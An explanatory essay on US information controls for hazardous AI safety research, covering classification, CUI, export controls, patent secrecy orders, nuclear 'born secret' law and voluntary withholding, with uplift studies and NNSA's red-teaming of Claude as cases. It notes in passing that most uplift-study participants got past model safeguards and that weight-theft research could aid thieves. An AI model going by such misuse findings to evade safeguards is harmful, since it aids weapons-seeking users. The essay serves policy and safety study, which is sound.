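# Information control for hazardous AI safety research, from government classification to voluntary secrecy

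## The four tiers, and why some AI safety findings are restricted

AI safety research studies how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Some of its findings could themselves help someone do harm, such as how far a chatbot can take an amateur towards making a virus, or how a thief could copy a company's most capable model. In the United States, four tiers of restriction can keep such a finding from the public. The government can classify it. An agency can hold it as controlled unclassified information (CUI), a label for material that isn't classified but that agencies must or may protect under a law, a regulation or a policy covering the whole government. Export controls can forbid its holder to pass it to certain foreign people or places without a licence. Researchers can also voluntarily withhold it, a choice that does not rest on any law.

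One such finding came in early 2026 from a team at the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and two universities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on hard, computer-based problems relevant to biological weapons. Some participants could use several large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots), and the others had only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% without the models and over 17% with them. The novices with LLMs beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks for which the team had expert scores. About nine in ten of those with access did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

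Zhang and colleagues conceded that their paper carried a risk because it reveals that amateurs can now draw on expertise they once lacked. They published anyway, arguing that hiding the evidence would obscure a fast-changing danger and slow the design of safeguards. To limit the risk, they left out operational detail and reported aggregated results. This makes the work harder to check, because sceptical readers often need the same details that would help an attacker.

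### Information hazards

The usual name for this risk, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Bostrom distinguished several ways information can lead to harm, and three of them matter for AI. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general notion whose details a capable person can work out alone. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to make others try it. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. Would-be attackers have many options and little idea which would work, so a warning that singles out the most dangerous one narrows their search.

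Zhang and colleagues described their paper as an attention hazard, which seems right, since the models they tested were already on sale. The test questions and their answers would be closer to a data hazard, and even a scoring rubric can be one. The developer of a model named Beam worked with a firm called Nemesys Insights on the rubric for a small trial of whether the model helped amateurs plan the reconstruction of a virus. A good rubric for that task lists what a good plan contains, so the developer took care that the rubric would not itself be an information hazard, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

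Keeping quiet is not always the safe choice. Bostrom argued that clumsy suppression often backfires because an adversary who notices it infers that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom also catalogued only harms, without weighing them against the benefits of openness. A finding can therefore be an information hazard and still be worth publishing.

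Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so it excludes false findings, though these can still do a lot of damage to people who rely on them. A team that restricts a result as too dangerous is therefore also assuming that the result is correct, and the restriction reduces the number of people who could discover an error.

### Weights, red-teaming, evaluations and uplift

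Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, without the safeguards its developer puts around it. Some developers let anyone download their weights, and these models are called "open-weight". Others guard their weights closely. Research on how weights might be stolen helps these developers fix weaknesses, but it also helps thieves plan an attack.

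Red-teaming is a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. In AI, it often means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A successful red team produces a collection of working attacks.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually by scoring it on a fixed set of tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that on one such evaluation, the Virology Capabilities Test, the leading reasoning model of the time outperformed 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems.

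An uplift study measures the difference a model makes to a person. Researchers compare how people perform a task with the model and how they perform it without, against some baseline such as ordinary internet access. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) expresses the result as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people alone)

A U of 1 means the model made no difference, and a U of 5 means people did five times as well. For the Zhang study, U is roughly 3.5. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it is a ratio of odds rather than percentages. U depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Beam's developer compared its model with Kimi K3, a rival model, to find out how much risk the release would add to what already existed. It concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The trial had a small sample, one large outlier and no statistically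 significant result, so it is weak evidence either way.

Capability evaluations and uplift studies can disagree badly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks, as they attempted tasks that together model the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The LLMs in the study did very well on written tests, but only 4 of the 77 people with LLMs finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone. That makes U about 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a serious hindrance to a more than twofold improvement.

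Some of the gap is due to the users. In the Zhang study, the models working alone often beat the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% and the novices 25%. An uplift study can therefore understate what a more skilful user would get from the same model. More such findings are coming, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists uplift studies among its priorities for biological and chemical security.

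### The tiers compared

What happens to findings like these depends more on their subject, who produced them, and for whom than on how dangerous they are.

Classification applies to information that the federal government owns, produces or controls. Its legal basis is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which is still in force. Officials may classify information if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, according to the summary on The IT Law Wiki. The markings are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.13 Classification*, only an official with written authority can make the original decision to classify. Nuclear weapons information is the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes it secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, under the name Restricted Data.

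CUI is a broader tier, with over 120 categories according to a list from the Association of American Universities (AAU), including student records, health information and export-controlled research. The President created the programme in 2010 with Executive Order 13556, and the working rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016). The definition covers information that the government creates or possesses, or that others create or possess on its behalf. It excludes anything a private organisation made for itself and keeps on its own systems. A company's private uplift study is therefore not CUI, though the same study could be if it were done under a government contract.

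Export controls depend on the subject matter, so they can apply to a private laboratory that has never dealt with the government. The State Department runs the rules for military technology (the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR), and the Commerce Department runs those for civilian technology with military uses (the Export Administration Regulations, or EAR). Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export".

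Penalties also vary. Prosecutors usually charge leaks of classified information under the Espionage Act, whose main section carries up to 10 years in prison. The Arms Export Control Act and the Export Control Reform Act allow up to 20 years for wilful violations. CUI has no general criminal penalty of its own.

| | Classified | Controlled unclassified (CUI) | Export-controlled | Voluntarily withheld |
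|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal authority** | Executive Order 13526; the Atomic Energy Act for Restricted Data | Executive Order 13556, plus the law or policy behind each category | Arms Export Control Act (ITAR); Export Control Reform Act (EAR) | None beyond ownership and contract |
| **Who decides** | An official with written authority; for Restricted Data, Congress already has | The designating agency, within approved categories | State and Commerce write the lists; the holder must check them | The researchers or their employer |
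| **Who may see it** | People with a security clearance whose work needs it | Anyone whose access serves a lawful government purpose, unless extra limits apply | US citizens and permanent residents; other people may need a licence | Whomever the holder chooses |
| **Penalty for disclosure** | Prison; loss of clearance | Workplace discipline, contract consequences, and any penalty in the underlying law | Prison and heavy fines | Dismissal or a lawsuit, if a contract forbids disclosure |
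| **How the restriction ends** | Declassification, by date, review or appeal; Restricted Data has no expiry date | Decontrol, by date, event or agency decision | The agency changes its list, or the information lawfully becomes public | The holder publishes, or someone else finds the same thing |

Declassification is less orderly in practice than the bottom row suggests. The 2009 order includes the principle that "No information may remain classified indefinitely," which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) counted among the order's outstanding features. Final appeals go to an interagency panel, where over 1,200 are waiting, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a statement from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) at the National Archives. More than half of them reached the panel because an agency had missed its own deadline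 for an answer.

### Why the tiers are not a ladder

The tiers in the table exclude different people, so they don't form a simple scale from strictest to loosest. For example, neither an American researcher without a clearance nor a French colleague in the same office can read a classified annex. A technical file under export control can be open to the American but closed to the French colleague until a licence arrives. A CUI memo can be open to both if their work serves a government purpose and the agency has added no further limit.

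One document can also fall under several tiers at once. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, when a document contains both CUI and classified material, the writer must mark the CUI portions separately so that readers can tell them from the classified and uncontrolled ones. Writers should keep Restricted Data out of CUI documents where they can, and follow a second set of marking rules where they can't. CUI excludes classified information by definition, so a single sentence can't be both, but it can be both CUI and export-controlled because export-controlled research is one of the CUI categories.

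A government report on a model's biological abilities might contain a classified paragraph about a particular adversary, several pages of CUI about the company's product, and some technical data that no foreign national may see without a licence. It might also lack test results that the company declined to hand over. The tier therefore has to be decided separately for each paragraph.

### Controlled is different from unpublished

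Much of what the public cannot read is not under any control. Federal rules call the government's share of it "uncontrolled unclassified information". Agencies must still keep this material on secure systems, as they do all their information, but it is missing from public websites only because they have not released it. When an agency decontrols a document, its staff can stop following the CUI handling rules, but they still need separate permission to publish it.

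An agency may have to give a CUI document to someone who asks for it under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request federal records. The agency must base its decision on the document's content, not its marking, and may still have to control its own copy after the release.

The distinction matters most to someone who wants to challenge a restriction. Someone who lawfully holds a CUI document and thinks the marking is wrong can challenge it, anonymously if they prefer, and the rules forbid agencies to use the marking to hide negligence or prevent embarrassment. Outsiders can also request unpublished agency documents under the Freedom of Information Act. They generally have neither option for a company's unpublished safety results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a voluntary substitute in which a committee that includes an independent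 safety reviewer and an outside expert would sign a written account of who could misuse the finding and how, and would set a date or condition for reviewing the decision. Without a procedure like this, according to the paper, an exception for information hazards could become a cover for "selective opacity".

### Who can find a mistake

The Hong trial illustrates why access matters, because the first reading of it was partly wrong. Some people took the result as proof that amateurs still can't make a dangerous virus without hands-on laboratory skill, which no chatbot can pass on. In one step of the trial, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a stock and join them by the right method. The published analysis counted 56 people in the LLM group as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 went on to make the correct product, so the problem seemed to be the laboratory work.

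*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, re-examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and chat transcripts. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces at once, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the earlier count. Nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway. Still, a fair part of the barrier was bad advice from mid-2025 models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, which makes the original result less reassuring.

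Two outside organisations found this, and they needed much more detailed records than a journal article contains. If an agency had classified the trial, only people with clearances could have done this work. If export controls had covered the transcripts, a foreign reviewer might have needed a licence to open them. And if Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, had kept its notebooks to itself, the count of 56 would probably still stand. Each tier should therefore be judged not only by the harm it prevents, but also by what it protects, whom it shuts out, and who can still find mistakes.

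## How research becomes classified, and when the government can classify private AI work

Executive Order 13526, which replaced a 1995 order, is the basis of the classified tier. No later president appears to have amended it, and in August 2026 ISOO, which oversees classification across the government, cited it as the source of the current rules. In 2025 President Trump gave agencies 45 days to report whether their policies led them to classify too much, according to ExecutiveGov's *EO Grants Federal Officials Full Access to Unclassified Agency Data*, but this request did not change the order.

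### How an official classifies a finding

Under the Obama administration's order, an official can classify information for the first time only if four conditions all hold:

1. The official has written authority to classify.
2. The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
3. The information concerns at least one of eight listed subjects.
4. The official can reasonably expect unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

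The list of subjects rarely excludes AI safety research, because it includes cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons would easily fit. Whether the research can be classified therefore usually depends on the condition about ownership and control.

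The level depends on the expected harm, which is "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. An official in significant doubt is supposed to choose the lower level or not classify at all, but the order gives nobody a right to enforce this in court.

Staff without this authority can still mark documents through derivative classification, which applies an existing decision to new material. An engineer who summarises a Secret briefing must mark the summary Secret. Staff can also work from a classification guide, an agency's list of which facts about a subject are classified, at what level and for how long. A guide for AI testing might leave a model's overall score unclassified but make the individual tasks Secret. One overcautious entry in a guide can restrict every later document on the subject. In 2010 the Federation of American Scientists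 said that more than two thousand guides were in use.

To read any of this, a person needs a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know", which means that someone in the executive branch has decided the person requires specific information to perform or assist with a government function. A cleared biologist at one agency may therefore be unable to read another agency's evaluation. Agencies can waive the need to know for historians and some former officials, but the order has no similar waiver for a scientist who only wants to check a result.

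Holders also can't take classified material off official premises without permission, and they must keep it on systems that shut out unauthorised people. In practice this means approved rooms and separate networks. These rules complicate AI testing, because typing a question into an ordinary chatbot sends it to someone else's computers. In a March notice, ISOO (2026) told agency staff not to put classified information into any AI system connected to the internet or to another environment not accredited for classified information. An evaluator with classified questions therefore has to run the model on an accredited network.

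The classifying official must set a date or event for declassification. If no earlier date is possible, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25. Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified at 25 years, but agencies can exempt information that would help someone make weapons of mass destruction, weaken US cryptologic systems or expose current vulnerabilities. These exemptions can last 50 years or more, and they cover the subjects most likely to come up in AI safety research. Even ten years is a long time in a field where the results of a laboratory trial from mid-2025 were partly out of date by 2026.

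The Code of Federal Regulations requires contractors to keep protecting classified information even after it has appeared in the press, until the agency tells them otherwise.

### When public facts add up to a secret

Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified facts. The order's compilation rule allows this only if the facts together reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone, and that connection itself qualifies for classification.

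In an invented example, a federal testing centre writes a report on a model called Heron from three public sources. The developer's published test results show that Heron can reliably break into one type of industrial controller. A notice from the manufacturer lists the products that contain the controller. Federal purchasing records show which military bases bought those products for their water systems. A table combining these sources would list the bases whose water Heron could help an attacker cut off. An official could easily describe the damage from publishing that table, so it could be classified Secret even though every fact in it remains public.

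The centre's staff would then have to mark the secret portions and, where feasible, move them to a classified annex so that the rest of the report could circulate. Readers without a clearance could check Heron's test results, but they couldn't check whether the centre had matched them to the right bases. If a journalist built the same table from the same sources, the order would not apply, because the government would neither own nor control the journalist's work.

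### What officials may not classify

The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. An agency can't classify a report just because it bungled the evaluation, but it can classify one that also describes a real vulnerability, and outsiders have no way to tell the two cases apart.

Officials also cannot classify "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". The order doesn't define basic research. A mathematical result about why some training methods fail would probably qualify, but a red-team report on one company's product probably wouldn't. A biological uplift study is clearly related to national security, however basic the science.

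People with authorised access can challenge a classification, and the order protects them from retribution. A contractor who has had no answer after 120 days can appeal to the interagency panel. According to ISOO, the panel's decisions bind the whole government unless the President overrules them. Members of the public can request a declassification review, but they must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it. That is hard for an evaluation they have never heard of, and the agency may refuse to confirm that it exists.

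### A private laboratory's own finding

If an AI company, using its own money and staff, discovers that its model can help design a dangerous pathogen, the finding is generally outside the order because the government did not produce it and does not own it. This is true even though the subject is on the order's list and the damage is easy to describe. The company may still have to consider export controls.

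Under the Code of Federal Regulations, information that a contractor with a security clearance develops outside a classified contract can be classified only if it meets two tests. It must incorporate classified information that the contractor had already received, and the government must at least partly own it, have commissioned it or control it. A contractor who suspects that a finding qualifies must protect it and send it to the interested agency, which under the order has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

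NASA's rule on research proposals, which LegalFix's *§ 1203.405* reproduces, follows the same logic. If NASA turns down a private proposal but thinks it would merit classification "if it were under Government jurisdiction", the agency should tell the contractor why safeguarding would be appropriate, but the contractor is free to ignore this advice.

The meaning of "control" is uncertain because the order doesn't define it. If a company briefs officials on a finding, the government can classify its own memo about the briefing, but it would have a much weaker claim to the company's original records, particularly if they contain nothing from classified sources.

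In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use while testing unreleased models. Both reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted officials "on what to disclose and when", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had also asked the leading laboratories to pause this line of work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei likened the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The government needs no classification authority to make such a request. A company can refuse, at the risk of damaging its relations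 with the government, but the public has no classification marking to challenge and no date on which the secrecy ends.

### How private work comes inside the order

Private AI work becomes classified most directly through a government contract. Work that a company produces for an agency meets the condition about ownership and control, and the agency attaches a specification to the contract that identifies which elements are classified. The agency also makes the final decision on classification. An experiment that a company could publish if it paid for the work itself could therefore be Secret if an agency paid. Like contractors, university researchers on federal grants must protect anything they produce that seems to require classification and submit it to an agency.

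A company's work can also become classified when it draws on classified information. Suppose an intelligence agency gives a company a Secret list of techniques used by hostile hackers, and the company tests whether its model can reproduce them. A write-up that restates the techniques must also be marked Secret, though an overall score might be unclassified if the classification guide allows it. The government is beginning to test models on classified material, including a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities, so a company could learn that its model is dangerous and be unable to tell its uncleared engineers what to fix.

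### Secrecy orders on patents

The government can also impose secrecy on a patent application under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The Act is separate from Executive Order 13526 and applies even to private inventors who have never worked with the government.

Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, describes the procedure for patent secrecy orders. Patent Office staff screen new applications against a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to a defence or other agency. If the agency concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office imposes a secrecy order. The inventor, and anyone else who knows of the invention, must keep it secret or risk a fine, prison and the loss of the patent. In peacetime the order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. Inventors can appeal to the Secretary of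 Commerce, often without knowing what the objection was. They can also seek compensation, a right that a 1980 congressional report called "more illusory than real".

The current list of subjects is classified. The most recent version the public can read, from 1971, included solar generators and inflatable boats, so an AI company can't safely assume that its work is too ordinary to attract the government's attention.

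The counts below for fiscal years 2020 to 2024 come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The 2025 figures come from two less authoritative sources, a web page called *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024, since updated) and a video called *Your patent sucks*. The 2025 total is at least consistent with the official 2024 figure plus 102 new orders minus 30 that the government lifted.

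| Fiscal year | New secrecy orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders in effect at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 6,471 |
| 2025 | 102 | 18 | 6,543 |

The Patent Office receives about 600,000 applications a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), so the new orders in 2025 affected roughly one in 6,000. Most orders apply to inventions that the government made or paid for. An order doesn't necessarily mean the invention is classified. Of the 356 new orders in 2024, 145 were export-control orders and 94 were for classified material.

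For AI safety research, the larger gap is that the Act depends on someone applying for a patent. Screeners never review a method that a company keeps as a trade secret or publishes without applying. US law also lets inventors disclose an invention up to a year before they apply. Nestor argues that a reform in 2013 widened this exception and made secrecy orders less effective, since an invention may already be public when the Patent Office first sees it.

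### A statute for AI research

Some people want Congress to let agencies classify private AI research. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a law that would do this, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act's treatment of Restricted Data. In the paper's analogy, if computer chips are the fissile material of the future, "algorithmic advances are the nuclear science". Agencies could classify certain kinds of AI research wherever it took place, and publishing it would carry penalties like those for other classified information.

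They conclude that no agency has this power now and that only Congress can grant it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it takes on something so important. A new statute would also have to exempt the agency from ordinary procedure, which can be slow. For example, approval to collect information from ten or more people or companies can take 208 days before the White House budget office even begins its final review.

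The nuclear analogy is weakest on enforcement. Someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still needs uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard, whereas someone who learns a better way to train an AI model needs computers, which are widely sold. Mark and Scher acknowledge this difficulty but see it as a reason for a strong classification scheme. It could equally be a reason to doubt that one would work, because nuclear controls have relied on scarce materials as well as secrecy, and AI controls would have to rely on secrecy alone.

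### The First Amendment objection

Such a law would also face a constitutional challenge. An order that forbids publication in advance is a "prior restraint", which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. Mark and Scher accept that enforcing a classification scheme against AI researchers would be a classic example of one.

The leading case dates from 1971, when the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Classification alone did not prevent the newspaper from printing the study, so the government had to ask the courts for an order, and the Supreme Court refused. The test lawyers take from the case is whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. In 1979, a judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but that case ended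 before a higher court could rule.

The government could prove what a nuclear bomb does. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that no comparable proof existed for AI, and that no clear precedent allowed a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction. The government would have its best chance in court against a paper with a tested recipe for a pathogen. A paper on a more efficient training method would be much harder to suppress, yet that is the kind of research they single out in their nuclear analogy. Supporters of restraint can reply that if a court waits for proof of a catastrophe, the proof will come too late. That is a serious argument for changing the legal test, but it doesn't satisfy the current one.

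The objection is weaker against a law on releasing model weights. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, because weights are instructions to a machine, whereas a research paper communicates ideas to people.

Patent secrecy orders on private inventors raise the same problem. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) considered them especially vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, but knew of no such challenge that had reached a court. Nestor argues that this is partly because inventors struggle to get the constitutional question before a judge while an order is in force. The survival of these orders is therefore poor evidence that a broader law for AI would survive a constitutional challenge.

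The government might not meet the Pentagon Papers test even for the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief. The government's lawyers would have to persuade a judge that publishing the methods would create an immediate danger, even though the weaknesses alone do not.

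## Nuclear weapons information, which is secret from the moment it exists

The US government has the power over private nuclear weapons research that it lacks over private AI research. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data is secret even if no official has ever seen it, and lawyers often call it "born secret".

The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines this information by three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. All information on these subjects is secret unless the government has declassified it. Civilian nuclear power depends on declassification, because the third subject would otherwise include how a reactor works.

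Information is Restricted Data if it fits the Act's definition, as Mark and Scher explain. Unlike with ordinary classified information, the government doesn't need to own or control it, so the Act reaches university physicists, private companies and students. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. The government classified his work, according to *AI “Born Secret”?*, an essay by Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson on how the Act might apply to AI.

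The main offence involving Restricted Data is sharing it with intent to injure the United States, or with "reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the country or to give a foreign nation an advantage. A physicist who works out a bomb design at home has produced Restricted Data, but she doesn't commit this offence unless she shares it. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop a person who is about to commit the offence.

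Officials decide when Restricted Data can become public. *42 U.S.C. § 2162* requires them to review the category continuously and to declassify whatever they can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Energy and defence officials can also jointly move information about the military use of weapons into a separate category, Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. They can move some weapon design information back to Restricted Data, according to the statute's text on GovInfo.

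The Act also restricts some nuclear information that isn't classified. Section 148 forbids unauthorised dissemination of unclassified controlled nuclear information (UCNI), which includes sensitive government information about the design of nuclear facilities and the security measures that protect them. A private company's own AI test would not be UCNI, but a test for the Department of Energy could contain some. UCNI reports can be almost as hard to find as classified ones. According to *Classified and Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI)*, a factsheet from the department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, a researcher can search the office's UCNI reports only with a need to know and an account on the secure network that also holds the classified reports. The search returns only descriptions, and the researcher must ask the site that produced a report for a copy.

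### The hydrogen bomb article

According to Mark and Scher, only one court has directly addressed information that is secret from the moment it is created. In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. He drew on public sources and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The magazine's managing editor sent the article to the department and asked it to verify the technical details.

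Officials replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data at the Secret level. They offered to help rewrite those passages, but the magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government sued on 8 March. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication the next day with a temporary order, and on 26 March he replaced it with a preliminary injunction, which was to last until the case was decided. He set out his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979).

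The government accepted that some of the material was already public, but argued that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". This argument resembles the compilation rule in ordinary classification, except that the author was a private citizen and no official had decided anything about his work before he wrote it. The magazine answered that any diligent reader could find the same facts, and that other countries already had them or could get them.

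Warren found that the article contained concepts that were vital to the bomb and missing from public sources. He didn't think it was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industrial base and many skilled people, but he worried that it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. As an example, he described how French physicists in the 1930s left an important effect out of their equation for a nuclear chain reaction, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

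He then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously harm free speech, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly letting it publish could lead to nuclear war. He considered appointing independent experts but decided that they would only add to the conflicting opinions he had already received. He offered the two sides a panel of five mediators with security clearances, who would try to settle which passages to cut. The Federation of American Scientists had urged a settlement, warning that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, might one day raise the same conflict. The offer did not lead to a settlement, and Warren issued the injunction.

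*United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an entry in The First Amendment Encyclopedia (Parker, 2009), describes how the secret got out despite the injunction. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator about published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, but his written response was classified, and the defendants could not get permission to read it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then explained the secret in a letter to another senator. After a newspaper printed his letter, the government gave up, and Morland's article appeared in November 1979.

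The case is a weak precedent. A district court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Warren ruled on written statements, before any trial. The whole opinion in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) is the word "DISMISSED", so no higher court has decided whether the government can constitutionally use the Act in this way. The Argonne physicists' letter also casts doubt on an important finding in the case, that the public literature contained no correct description of the American design. The department responded by making the physicists' evidence secret.

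But Parker thinks the ruling still guides judges, which is plausible, if only because they have no other case to look to. Warren also wrote that the danger would have justified an injunction even without the Act. That reasoning isn't limited to nuclear weapons, so a government lawyer trying to stop an AI paper would probably quote it.

### Whether a model's answers or weights could be Restricted Data

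Like Morland, a language model combines scattered public material when it answers a question. Zhang and Henderson argue that if a model's answer explains how to build a nuclear bomb, the developer may be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model learned only from public sources.

Zhang and Henderson distinguish between closed and open-weight models. A company that runs its own model can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers are secret. Once anyone can download the weights, filtering is extremely difficult. If people can retrieve Restricted Data from the weights, then the weights, or the part of them that holds the information, may have been secret since training. They suggest that the law might therefore already forbid releasing some capable models.

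Zhang and Henderson think the Act's knowledge requirement gives developers little protection, even though they don't intend to arm anyone. As they read the 1979 ruling, Warren assumed that the magazine had "reason to believe" its article would do harm once the government had shown the information was dangerous. AI companies have also publicly warned that their models could soon pose nuclear risks, and a prosecutor could use those warnings against them.

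This reading leaves out Warren's finding that, before the government sued, officials told the editors by telephone and in person that the article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would help other countries. The editors had thus been warned about a specific text. A company that says future models may be dangerous knows much less about any particular answer a model gives.

If the nuclear authorities tested a model and told its developer that the model produced Restricted Data, the developer would be in the editors' position. A developer that never asked for a test could more easily claim that it didn't know. The knowledge requirement might therefore discourage the testing that would reveal a problem, unless the government promises not to use the results against companies that cooperate.

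Developers also have trouble finding out whether a model's answer is secret. Models make mistakes, and a bomb design with a serious error is much less dangerous than a correct one, though the Act's definition might cover both. Only people who already know the secret can tell the difference, and they would give it away by confirming that an answer is right. The government sued *The Progressive* after the magazine asked for this kind of check.

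The argument is convincing for a model's answers and less so for its weights. An answer that revealed an undisclosed design would fit the definition as well as Morland's article did. Weights fit it less clearly because a model doesn't store a fact in one place that an official could mark as secret. The government would also have to reconcile the claim that weights communicate information, so that the Act applies, with the claim that they are mainly instructions to a machine, so that the First Amendment doesn't.

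### Controlling information or controlling materials

Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right approach. Morland and Phillips both arrived at secrets from public material without help from AI. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if models let an average person do the same, governments might do better to intervene later in the process. Phillips similarly thought his own design showed the need for stronger safeguards on plutonium.

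For a small group of terrorists this seems right. As Warren put it, "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." The case for secrecy is stronger against a government that has factories and scientists but lacks some of the ideas. Warren noted that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb in 1979, more than a quarter of a century after the first American test, and that even a delay can matter a great deal. However, a government with those resources could download an open-weight model and query it in private. Secrecy may still delay such a government, but controls on nuclear material keep working after the information gets out.

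### Testing Claude in a Top Secret environment

AI companies want to know whether their models reveal nuclear secrets, but they aren't allowed to know what the secrets are. The main attempt to solve this problem involves Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for US nuclear weapons.

In April 2024, NNSA specialists began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a Top Secret environment, looking for ways that people could misuse it to develop weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in such a setting, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The specialists later moved on to its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings because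 they were sensitive.

After a year of this work, NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The specialists drew on what they had learned in the classified tests but wrote the list at a level they could share with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic describes bridging the gap between a security agency and a private company as the hardest part of the project.

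The Department of Energy's *RD FRD Subject Area Indicators* (2021) is a public guide to the subjects and markings that suggest a document may contain Restricted Data. Readers can use a guide like this to recognize which documents need an expert's attention without learning the secrets.

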